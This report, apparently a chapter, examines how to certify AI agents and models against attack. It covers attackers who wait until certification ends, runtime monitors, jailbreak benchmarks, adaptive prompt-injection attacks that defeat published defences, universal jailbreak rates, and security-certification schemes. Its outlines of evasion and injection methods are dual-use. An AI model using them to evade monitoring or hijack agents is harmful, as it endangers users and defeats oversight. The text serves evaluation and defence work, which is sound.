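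- Nobody can withdraw the certificate, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
- The attacker still has access after certification.

These are easier to meet than they sound. Someone like the retailer's fraudster meets the first without trying, because he had not yet taken an interest in the agent when the laboratory tested it. The attacker only needs access to some of what the model reads and doesn't need to have tampered with the model itself.

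The proof is short. An attacker who does nothing until certification leaves the evaluator with the same observations as an unattacked system, so the certificate arrives at the same time and with the same probability. From then on he attacks at full strength. Let v be the failure rate under attack, p the rate without one, H the number of tasks after certification, and 1 − γ the probability that the evaluator certifies an unattacked system. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

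H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Suppose the fraudster can reach 1,000 complaints, the agent fails on half of those he tampers with and on 0.1% of the rest, and the laboratory passes 95% of sound agents. The formula gives about 474 extra failures. It doesn't include the number of tests, so a stricter test changes the figure only if the laboratory also fails more sound agents. The certificate's statistics are still correct for the period of the test.

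Singh also tested the strategy in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an agent handles banking tasks. All 48 test runs ended in a certificate, and each then continued both with and without an attack. The attacked versions broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks, and the unattacked versions in none of the 191 that produced a result. In a further experiment, Singh hid the certificate from the attacker, a language model, and gave it only a hint, correct 80% of the time, before each task. The attacker still worked out roughly when the testing had stopped, on average putting the probability that it was past certification at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

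Certificates were easy to earn in the experiments. In the main robot trials, the test only had to rule out a failure rate of 88% or more, and one system passed after three clean episodes. The theorem doesn't depend on this threshold, which Singh calls a diagnostic setting and doesn't propose as a safety standard.

Continued inspection changes the result, if someone can stop the system. Singh's monitor keeps a running score during use. For each of many possible raised failure rates, it calculates how much better that rate fits the record so far than the expected rate does, and it averages these values to get the score. When the score reaches 20, the system stops permanently. If an unattacked system's failure rate stays at or below the expected one, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

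Under this monitor, excess failures grow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, even if the attacker knows the rule and sees the score. For an expected failure rate of 22.5%, taken from one of Singh's robot tasks, the formula limits the excess to about 22 failures in 100 tasks and about 257 in 10,000. A simpler monitor that checks for only one raised failure rate is weaker, because an attacker who stays somewhat below that rate can continue indefinitely.

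In live trials of 24 tasks each, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81 and raised no false alarms in 48 unattacked runs. Part of the gain came from shutting the agent down, since the average number of tasks performed also fell by half. The monitor also needs a reliable record of failures, but the retailer might not learn of a stolen refund until the customer asked where her money was. By then the fraudster could have collected several more.

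### Mathematical certificates

Unlike a sample of tests, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers have developed such proofs mostly for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the proofs are meant to rule this out.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also moves slightly and still overlaps most of the old cloud, so the vote can change only by a limited amount. The answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

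R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)]

where σ is the strength of the noise, a and b are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.64. Because the program estimates the vote from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. A distance of 1 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier that Cohen and colleagues built for a distance of 0.5 was correct and provably stable on 49% of the pictures. For a distance of 3, the figure was 12%.

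Other methods build the limit into the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains networks whose outputs can change at most L times as fast as their inputs. Dividing the gap between the two highest scores by L√2 then gives a safe distance, which the program can compute from a single run without voting.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary testing. It takes one named attack, with a fixed limit on how far it may alter a picture, and searches for the settings that make the attack most effective. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and set the thresholds so that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of declaring a model safe if the attack, at its best settings, turns the model's answers from right to wrong on more than 10% of all pictures. They suggest that providers could use this to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. But the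 guarantee covers one attack at a time, and they acknowledge that it would fail if the attacker could choose how far to alter the picture.

### Why proofs of robustness may not give security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such certificates do not yet make a model secure. Their first objection is that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A program that calls every picture a cat would get a certificate for every picture. More seriously, a wrong answer can get a certificate even when an attacker caused it by altering the picture, so users can't tell from the certificate whether an attack has taken place.

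Their second objection concerns the measure of distance. An attacker may rotate or shift the picture, which moves it a long way by this measure although a person sees hardly any difference. He can also change every pixel very slightly. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives a distance of about 1.5. Nobody would notice this change, yet it lies well outside a certificate of 0.5. The attack might not work, but the certificate does not rule it out.

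Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that a word like "guarantee" may persuade users to drop other defences. They argue that this false confidence could outweigh the benefit of a partial improvement. This is the weakest part of their case, because it concerns how people describe certificates, and more careful labels would fix much of the problem.

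A better reply to the first objection is that a classifier that gets the original picture right with a certificate of 0.5 also gets every altered version within that distance right, whether or not anyone can detect the alteration. Researchers normally report the share of labelled test pictures for which this holds, so the figure already combines correctness with stability. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer cannot change while the attacker stays within the certified distance. The dispute is over whether attackers will stay within it, which depends on the system. An engineer may be able to limit how far someone can disturb a sealed sensor, but nothing limits what a stranger can write on a photograph. Pale lettering that darkens 2,000 pixels by 50 steps each has a distance of about 8.8, almost three times the largest that Cohen and colleagues report.

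The retailer's agent also does much more than classify pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that process both text and images, finds that certificates cover single components, such as the image encoder, and that certifying the whole chain from picture to instruction to action remains difficult. Built-in limits are hard to apply to language models because their attention mechanism has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no model of this type certified at distances comparable to those for older image networks.

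The retailer can more easily prove properties of the ordinary software around the model. A programmer can check the few lines of code that restrict refunds to the original card, and that restriction will hold whatever the model reads in a photograph. But it would not stop a customer from persuading the agent to refund a table that arrived in perfect condition.

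## Fixed test suites

The retailer still depends on tests for the agent itself, and published test suites are more elaborate than its laboratory's 2,000 typed messages. One of the newest comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities that writes shared tests for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains how the suite measures resistance to jailbreaks.

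### From requests to a grade

The team began with about 12,000 plainly worded harmful requests that MLCommons had published for practice. It tested them on 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, which showed that the requests could produce harmful answers. It then favoured requests that most of the models had handled safely, because a jailbreak can only defeat a safeguard that normally works. Two reviewers picked 24 short, clear requests in each of 11 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, making 264 in total.

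The team then collected 12 jailbreak methods from research papers, practitioners and the public, and invented none of its own. Some wrap the request in a role play, some place it inside a structured document, and others disguise it with unusual characters or codes. For each method, the team tried several settings on about 15 spare requests and kept the settings that succeeded most often. It then gave the 264 requests to eight models that anyone can download, first in plain form and then with jailbreaks applied. Each test was one typed message and one answer.

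A group of language models scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again on how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either scale means the answer is counted as unsafe. On average, the tested models answered 11.08% of the plain requests unsafely and 18.65% of the disguised ones. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the Resilience Gap.

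MLCommons grades a system by dividing its share of unsafe answers by a reference model's share. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", below 1.5 "Good", below 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". If the reference model answers 10% of requests unsafely, a system at 14% is Good and one at 16% is Fair. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, one unsafe answer in 1,000. A system could therefore move up a grade if MLCommons chose a less safe reference model.

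None of these grades is a pass or a fail, so a buyer, regulator or developer has to draw that line. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first draft of the benchmark, suggests that developers set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each category before release. The gap is a poor criterion by itself, because a system that already answers plain requests unsafely has less room to get worse. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they answered more safely under attack, perhaps because they recognised the disguises or failed to understand them. A sensible pass mark would also limit the share of unsafe answers under attack.

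The judge is probably the weakest part of the process. When the team compared it with human labels on 859 answers, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't apply to the main test, where the judge flagged an average of 18.65% of answers under attack, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would flag at least that share of any model's answers. The labelled answers were presumably harder to judge than most, so the error rate in the published grades is unknown. Maple and colleagues expect the comparison with a reference model to cancel errors that affect every system equally, but they accept that some errors may not.

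### What fixed suites do well

Two laboratories that use the same requests, settings and judge should get similar results. MLCommons (2026) developed its method because organisations were assembling their own informal collections of attacks, which made results hard to reproduce and coverage hard to justify to auditors and regulators. The method assigns every attack to exactly one class according to how the attack works. The two laboratories' results still won't match perfectly, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate from one session may not recur in the next and suggest repeating the test.

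A finished suite is also cheap to run, since it needs computing time rather than experts, and it leaves a record that a court can examine. Goel and colleagues want testers to keep the suite version, the judge's configuration and a log of every prompt and response, with digital fingerprints that would reveal tampering. If a regulator rejected a system on this evidence, the developer's experts could rerun the failed items and dispute them one by one. A red-teamer's general impression that the system seemed fragile would be much harder to dispute.

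Fixed suites are particularly good at catching old faults that return. The retailer could add the forged damage claim form to its suite, along with a few dozen variations, and run them whenever the developer updates the model. If an update undid the repair, the retailer would know the same day.

The same procedure shows which faults a new version has removed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on two versions of the model Grok for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI. Ten attacks reliably obtained help with biological weapons from Grok 4.3, and none did from Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of harm, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more vulnerable, so a developer who saw only the biological results would have reported a clear improvement.

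### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed test suite can show that a system resists the attacks it contains. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined how well such results predict resistance to other attacks. They studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers commonly measure such rates with a fixed set of known attacks or with automated attacks given little computing power.

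Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that try an input, score the result and use the score to improve the next input. They had four families of these:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internal workings which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, with a reward for success.
- Search methods keep the most promising inputs and have a language model produce variations of them.
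- Human attackers use their own ingenuity. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Each rate below is the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3 defences) | Added text reminds the model what to obey or refuse | Above 95% for all three |
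| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Filters (4) | A separate program looks for attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks (2) | A secret test shows whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | One bypassed in every case; 76% for the other, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The results of fixed and adaptive attacks differ most sharply for two defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both in AgentDojo, the simulated environment that Singh also used. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence, and contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting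 and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful approach presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and reminding the agent of the user's request doesn't help much against that.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so the filter with a 71% attack success rate is not necessarily better than a defence with 95%. They also gave the attackers large computing resources. In the filter tests, the attacking program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real outsider might not have. A retailer therefore shouldn't expect 95% of real attacks to succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

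Even so, the comparison weakens the case for fixed suites. In the AgentDojo tests, the defence and the environment stayed the same and only the attacks changed, yet the result fell from nearly perfect to nearly worthless.

The automated attacks had limits too. In a selected set of cases, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Although hundreds of people had more chances than one program, a laboratory that replaced its fixed test suite with an automated attacker would evidently still miss some flaws.

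### The American tests of hijacked agents

Government testers found a similar jump in a commercial model. In January 2025, NIST published an evaluation of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injections that make an agent take harmful actions. The current version is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers used AgentDojo to evaluate Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks.

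The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The American testers and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and tried them on other office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks, though developed only on office tasks, also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings.

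The rise from 11% to 81% doesn't seem to come from extra attempts, because AgentDojo normally allows one attempt per attack and CAISI mentions repetition only in a separate experiment. In that experiment, the testers made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, which the average doesn't show.

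Much larger tests followed in 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. They succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2%. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 81%, because it counts all the participants' failed attempts, while the 81% is for the best attack that a small team found. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once.

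In the contest, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A suite built from attacks on weak models may therefore reveal little about resistant ones. MLCommons chose its attack settings by their success against three fairly old models, which might help explain why some of the large models in its test did so well.

### How suites wear out

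Once a suite is public, developers can train their models on it. They may do this without intending to cheat, since the attacks are sensible training material and end up in the data that developers collect. Nasr and colleagues found that training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones. Against one model trained this way, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

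Developers also repair specific faults. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. Such a repair stops people who copy an attack from a forum, but someone who rewrites the attack may still succeed. The suite's score improves by the same amount whether or not rewritten attacks still work.

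A model can also learn to recognise the style of a test. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer may train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. The system then scores better but is less useful, so a laboratory should also include harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks and count the refusals.

Most of these suites send one message and judge one answer, but a real attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, compared attack success rates in single messages and in conversations. The rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Nova Lite. A developer that had prepared its model for single messages could pass many suites even if the model would give in to an attacker later in a conversation.

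### Hidden items, renewal and generated variants

MLCommons tries to slow this wear by keeping some material secret. Its ordinary safety benchmark has a public practice set and a private official set. For the jailbreak benchmark, it also withholds the disguised requests, the names of the attacks and the models that make up the judge. In 2025, Goel and colleagues planned to use hidden requests for version 1.0, but that version still took its 264 requests from the public practice set, so only their disguises are secret.

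Test items are hard to keep secret when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because every test message passes through them. Partly for this reason, MLCommons tested only models that it could run without the developer's involvement, which excluded many of the most widely used systems. Secrecy also weakens the advantage in court, since a developer can't dispute an item it isn't allowed to see. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors, which is a reasonable compromise if both sides trust the auditor. Even if the items stay secret, an attacker may think of a message that the suite doesn't include.

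Regularly renewing the tests deals with published attacks more directly. Ahmad and colleagues plan to update their results every quarter through new contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Each round gives people a chance to find attacks that developers haven't yet trained against.

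Renewing a test suite makes results harder to compare over time. The average Resilience Gap fell from 19.8 points in MLCommons' first draft to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Among the three smaller models in the new test, the gap was still about 21 points. A laboratory could separate changes in the systems from changes in the test by running the old and new suites once on the same systems, though it would have to pay for both runs.

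A third remedy is to generate new attacks automatically. Srivastava and colleagues cite one generator that exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed suites did. Timm and colleagues started with 67 simple techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

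| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Random generation understates what a skilled person can do with the same techniques. If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the rule of three puts the share of working combinations below about 0.3%, but that could still be 300,000 of the 100 million. The expert also found none in 500 attempts, which is reassuring, but all of those attempts used the same 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, mainly because of their cost, so their test doesn't cover the methods that defeated the 12 defences. A developer could also train on the generator's output, which would make its model safer against these techniques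 but make the next test less informative.

### Suites as a minimum requirement

FAR.AI treats its test as a minimum standard. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors already withstand, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states that a pass "is not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

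A fixed suite works well as a minimum requirement because failing it is much stronger evidence than passing it. If a known attack reliably gets instructions for a weapon from a model, a buyer doesn't need to know how the model would handle an unknown attack. But when contracts depend on passing, developers soon start working towards the test, and Nasr and colleagues warn them against designing defences to beat particular test attacks. A buyer can reduce this problem by rejecting systems that fail and giving no extra credit for a high score. The retailer could apply the same rule to its agent, stopping the release if the agent fails and treating a pass only as a sign that it is ready for someone to make a serious attempt to break it.

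## Testing against a graded attacker in security certification

Testers can't keep trying to break a system forever, so a buyer who hears that they failed will want to know how hard they tried. For decades, makers of security chips have been able to answer this with a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products such as smartcards and firewalls. The certificate specifies the strongest class of attacker that the product should resist.

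The developer chooses that class in the security target, the document that also sets the scope. An accredited laboratory then looks for weaknesses, and a public body issues the certificate if the laboratory finds none that an attacker of the chosen class could exploit. A certified product may still have weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, and the laboratory may know about them.

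### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability assessment, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) describes how evaluators should search for vulnerabilities at each level and rate what they find. The rating, called attack potential, combines the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

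| Level | How the evaluators search | The product must resist an attacker rated | A successful attack must score at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public reports of known flaws | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also their own unstructured analysis | Basic | 10 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Analysis focused on suspicious parts of the design, with a search of research literature | Enhanced-Basic | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A planned, methodical analysis of all the design evidence | Moderate | 20 |
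| AVA_VAN.5 | The same, against a stronger attacker | High | 25 |

The evaluators list the attacks that seem possible and score each one on paper. Where the paper analysis leaves doubt, they try the attack. If a single successful attack scores below the limit for the chosen level, the product fails. The points come from five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
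| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy (under a day and fewer than ten samples) 1, moderate (under a month and fewer than a hundred) 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

Suppose an expert attacker wants to copy the electronic key card to an office building. She spends six weeks on it (7 points for time and 6 for expertise), using a manual that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). She has to borrow an employee's card for an afternoon (1) and needs a device for measuring the chip's power consumption (4). The total is 21, so the card could still hold a certificate at AVA_VAN.4 but not at AVA_VAN.5.

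If she then publishes her method with ready-made software, the next burglar needs a day, some competence, the borrowed card and the device. That attack scores 8, so the same card now fails at every level. The methodology allows for the fact that freely distributed tools can reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

The methodology's point values are, by its own description, "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. Its worked example also departs slightly from its tables. In the example, a terminal accepts pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456, which leaves 5,026 possibilities at the shortest length. An attacker who avoids triggering the lock can make 60 guesses an hour, so he needs about 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack a total of 1 point, for a layman with easy access and standard equipment.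 Under the tables, the time alone earns 1 point and easy access earns another. The result is a clear failure with either score, but a disputed point matters more when an attack scores 24 or 25.

The chosen level also limits what the evaluators look for. FMV, the Swedish agency that publishes guidance for its national scheme, explains that an evaluation at AVA_VAN.2 would not consider attacks that need a Moderate or higher attack potential. A buyer of such a product therefore learns very little about how well it resists skilled attackers. At every level, the vulnerability assessment leaves out weaknesses in the cryptographic algorithms themselves. Evaluators check separately whether the product carries out the algorithms correctly, when they examine its design and test its functions.

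In May, ISO/IEC published a revised edition of the methodology as an international standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). According to the Common Criteria portal, laboratories that work from the 2022 text must also apply the latest list of corrections. The list has grown to 263 pages, which CCUF (2026), an association of the scheme's users, describes as a practical difficulty in current evaluations.

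### The flaw in Infineon's chips

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) presented an attack on Infineon's security chips, whose cryptographic software library leaked secret keys. Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had passed through about 80 evaluations. The trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect computers, were certified at AVA_VAN.4, the second-highest level, and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest, although the abstract describes all the evaluations as highest-level.

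Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. The website sends a challenge, and the chip inside the YubiKey signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip. For each signature, the chip also picks a secret random number, k, which it uses only once. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key d from

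d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

where r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is a digest of the signed message, and N is a fixed public number. An observer of the exchange can know all of these except k.

To produce the signature, the chip has to calculate the inverse of k, which Infineon's library did by a series of divisions. The time each division took depended on the numbers involved. The chip gives off a faint electromagnetic signal as it works, and Roche could time the individual steps with a probe held just above it. Infineon had added a defence, multiplying k by another random number before the calculation. But that number was only 32 bits long, so it had about four billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

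The signal is too weak to pick up from a distance, so the attacker needs the device itself. He has to open the plastic case, take measurements for a few minutes, and close the case again to keep the owner from noticing. The calculation afterwards took Roche about a day, and he thinks better engineering would bring it under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for an oscilloscope, though he believes a cheaper one could have worked. The attacker must repeat the measurements for each website account, and for many accounts he also needs the victim's password. NinjaLab, Roche's company, therefore advises people to keep using affected devices, which still protect them against the much more common threat of fake login pages.

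### Why the evaluators may have missed it

The flaw was within the evaluation's scope. The methodology requires evaluators to consider leaks through timing, power use and radiation, and the flaw lay in Infineon's own code, not in the mathematics of the algorithm. The evaluators could also read the source code, which Roche could not.

The evaluators most likely missed the flaw because they were looking for attacks that somebody had already described. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on this method of calculating inverses. In 2020, researchers had called the method safe in such settings as far as they knew, while noting that its resistance remained an open problem. A laboratory that relied on the literature had no particular reason to spend weeks on it. This doesn't fully excuse the evaluators. Roche found it surprising at first sight that such a sensitive operation took a varying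 amount of time, and somebody with the source code could have noticed the same thing.

The eighty evaluations also provided far less evidence than eighty independent ones would have, because most concerned closely related chips and successive versions of one library, and evaluators who share methods tend to miss the same flaws. Under the correction for correlated tests from the discussion of sampling, 80 evaluations whose results have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. The 0.9 is only an illustration, but the true correlation was evidently high for this flaw.

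Persistence probably mattered too. Roche began in early 2022, failed to get an attack to work in 2023, gave up that summer and returned to the project in 2024. He succeeded against a test card on 21 March and against the YubiKey on 5 April. A commercial laboratory with a client and a deadline could hardly work this way.

Under the points table, a laboratory that had known about the flaw could still have certified the chip at the highest level, because an outsider would need more than four months to discover it. On the general table, Roche's attack would earn 6 points for expertise, 1 for access and 4 for equipment, and probably none for knowledge, since he used public documents and products on open sale, for a total of 11 before counting time. His project had long pauses, so his working time is unclear. Four months would bring the score to 24, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5, but five months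 would bring it to 26, and the chip would pass. Once Roche had published, an attacker could skip the discovery, and the score fell to about 12.

Evaluators of smartcards and similar chips partly address this by using their own version of the table, which rates finding an attack and repeating it separately, so none of these totals is an official score. But any scheme that gives credit for an attack being hard to find depends on the attack staying private once someone finds it.

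### Updates and new certificates

Roche told Infineon, Yubico and the French and German certification bodies about the flaw on 19 April 2024, more than four months before he published it. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version on 6 May. That protected only new devices, because a YubiKey's software cannot be updated after the device leaves the factory.

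Infineon told Roche in July that it had a working patch. The patch lengthened the random multiplier from 32 bits to the full size of the numbers in the calculation, which makes it impossible to guess. Infineon offered him a patched chip to check, but he declined because he could not easily have confirmed what had changed without the source code. He left that job to the certification laboratories, whose failure he had exposed, because he thought they were better placed to do it.

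According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the German Federal Office for Information Security issued three new certificates in 2024 for TPMs with updated software. It was still analyzing other products at the time. The office said that some products could be updated and that owners of others might have to manage the risk. It had already announced that German identity cards were not vulnerable.

In a March 2025 talk also titled *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed new certificates for nine chips in addition to the three for TPMs. Infineon had released new versions of the library for three of its four chip families, but not for the oldest, which includes the YubiKey's chip. Recertification thus covered future products, while vulnerable devices already sold remained in use until someone replaced them.

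This was the company's second such failure. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University had found a flaw, known as ROCA, in another part of Infineon's certified software. The software generated RSA keys from prime numbers that followed a pattern. An attacker could recognise the pattern in the public key and, for common key lengths, calculate the private key without touching the chip. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. As with EUCLEAK, independent researchers found the flaw after accredited laboratories had passed the product.

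Nobody knows how many weaknesses evaluators have caught in these chips before sale, because developers fix those quietly. Two famous failures therefore can't show that the evaluations are useless, but they do show that buyers should have a plan in case a certified product breaks. Users still learn of serious flaws in certified products. In July 2026, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned on its *Common Criteria* page of a critical vulnerability in a certified Cisco router and told users to install a newer version.

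### Attack tests for banks

European banking regulators also require open-ended attacks, but the claim in the resulting document is much smaller. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a red team imitates real criminals or spies and attacks the firm's live systems. National and European authorities select firms by their importance to the financial system, their risks and the maturity of their technology. Large banks and clearing houses are typical candidates, and very small firms are exempt. A selected firm must normally run a test at least every three years, though its authority can ask for more or less frequent tests.

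The bank proposes which of its critical functions the test should cover, and the authority has to approve the choice. This is a useful check, because a bank that would prefer to leave out its oldest payment system has to persuade the authority. A threat-intelligence firm then studies who might attack this particular bank and how. A small group inside the bank selects at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals, again with the authority's approval. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks, and the bank's ordinary defenders don't know about the test.

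Banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses the red team found. The authority then issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, not that the bank withstood the attack. A bank whose red team reached the payment system in a week can receive the same attestation as one whose red team made no progress. The attestation's main purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries accept the test without ordering another.

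The arrangement gives banks less reason to hire a lenient red team, because a successful attack carries no formal penalty. But customers can't tell from the attestations which of two banks is more secure. The three scenarios also describe attackers already considered likely, so they may miss a group with an unfamiliar method. DORA addresses this by requiring repeated tests, each using new threat intelligence.

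### Voting machines

California tested its voting machines against attackers only after certifying them. In 2007 its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned researchers led by the University of California to review systems from three manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The systems had also passed federal testing. Some researchers read the source code and others tried to break into the systems.

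The red teams got past the security of all three systems within weeks. One of the most serious findings was that malicious software introduced through one machine could spread to a county's central computer and from there to other machines. In August 2007 Bowen withdrew the approvals and reinstated them with conditions. For the Diebold and Sequoia systems, she limited each polling place to one touchscreen machine, mainly for voters with disabilities.

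Manufacturers and some election officials objected that the test was unrealistic because the researchers had documents and access that no voter would have, and faced no poll workers or seals. The objection had some force, but it assumed that every attacker would be a voter. An election employee or a supplier's technician might have had both the documents and the access. The two sides were arguing about attack potential without a scale for it. On a points table, confidential documents and long access would each have raised the score of an attack, and the state could have decided openly which total it was prepared to accept.

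Testing against a fixed list of requirements had missed these weaknesses largely because nobody had asked the testers to look for them. The current federal guidelines, which states can choose whether to adopt, include open-ended vulnerability testing. The testers start from something an attacker might want, such as altered vote totals, and look for any way to achieve it. They still work within a budget, so a report that they found nothing needs to include who they were, what they had access to and how long they tried.

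### Scoring attacks on AI models

The retailer's certificate would have been more informative if it had specified an attacker. Under the Common Criteria points table, a fraudster who is proficient with language models and takes a week to perfect a note hidden in a photograph scores 4 points, so the agent would have failed at every level, even though it passed all 2,000 typed messages.

An attack on a public chatbot doesn't earn most of the points that help a chip reach a high rating. Anyone can use the chatbot from an ordinary computer, and many attacks need no confidential information, so the remaining points come from time and expertise. A model would have to resist one expert, who counts for 6 points, for more than two weeks to reach the lowest level, more than two months for AVA_VAN.3, and more than six months for AVA_VAN.5. The table behind these periods was meant for other products,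 but they give some idea of how much testing a strong claim would need.

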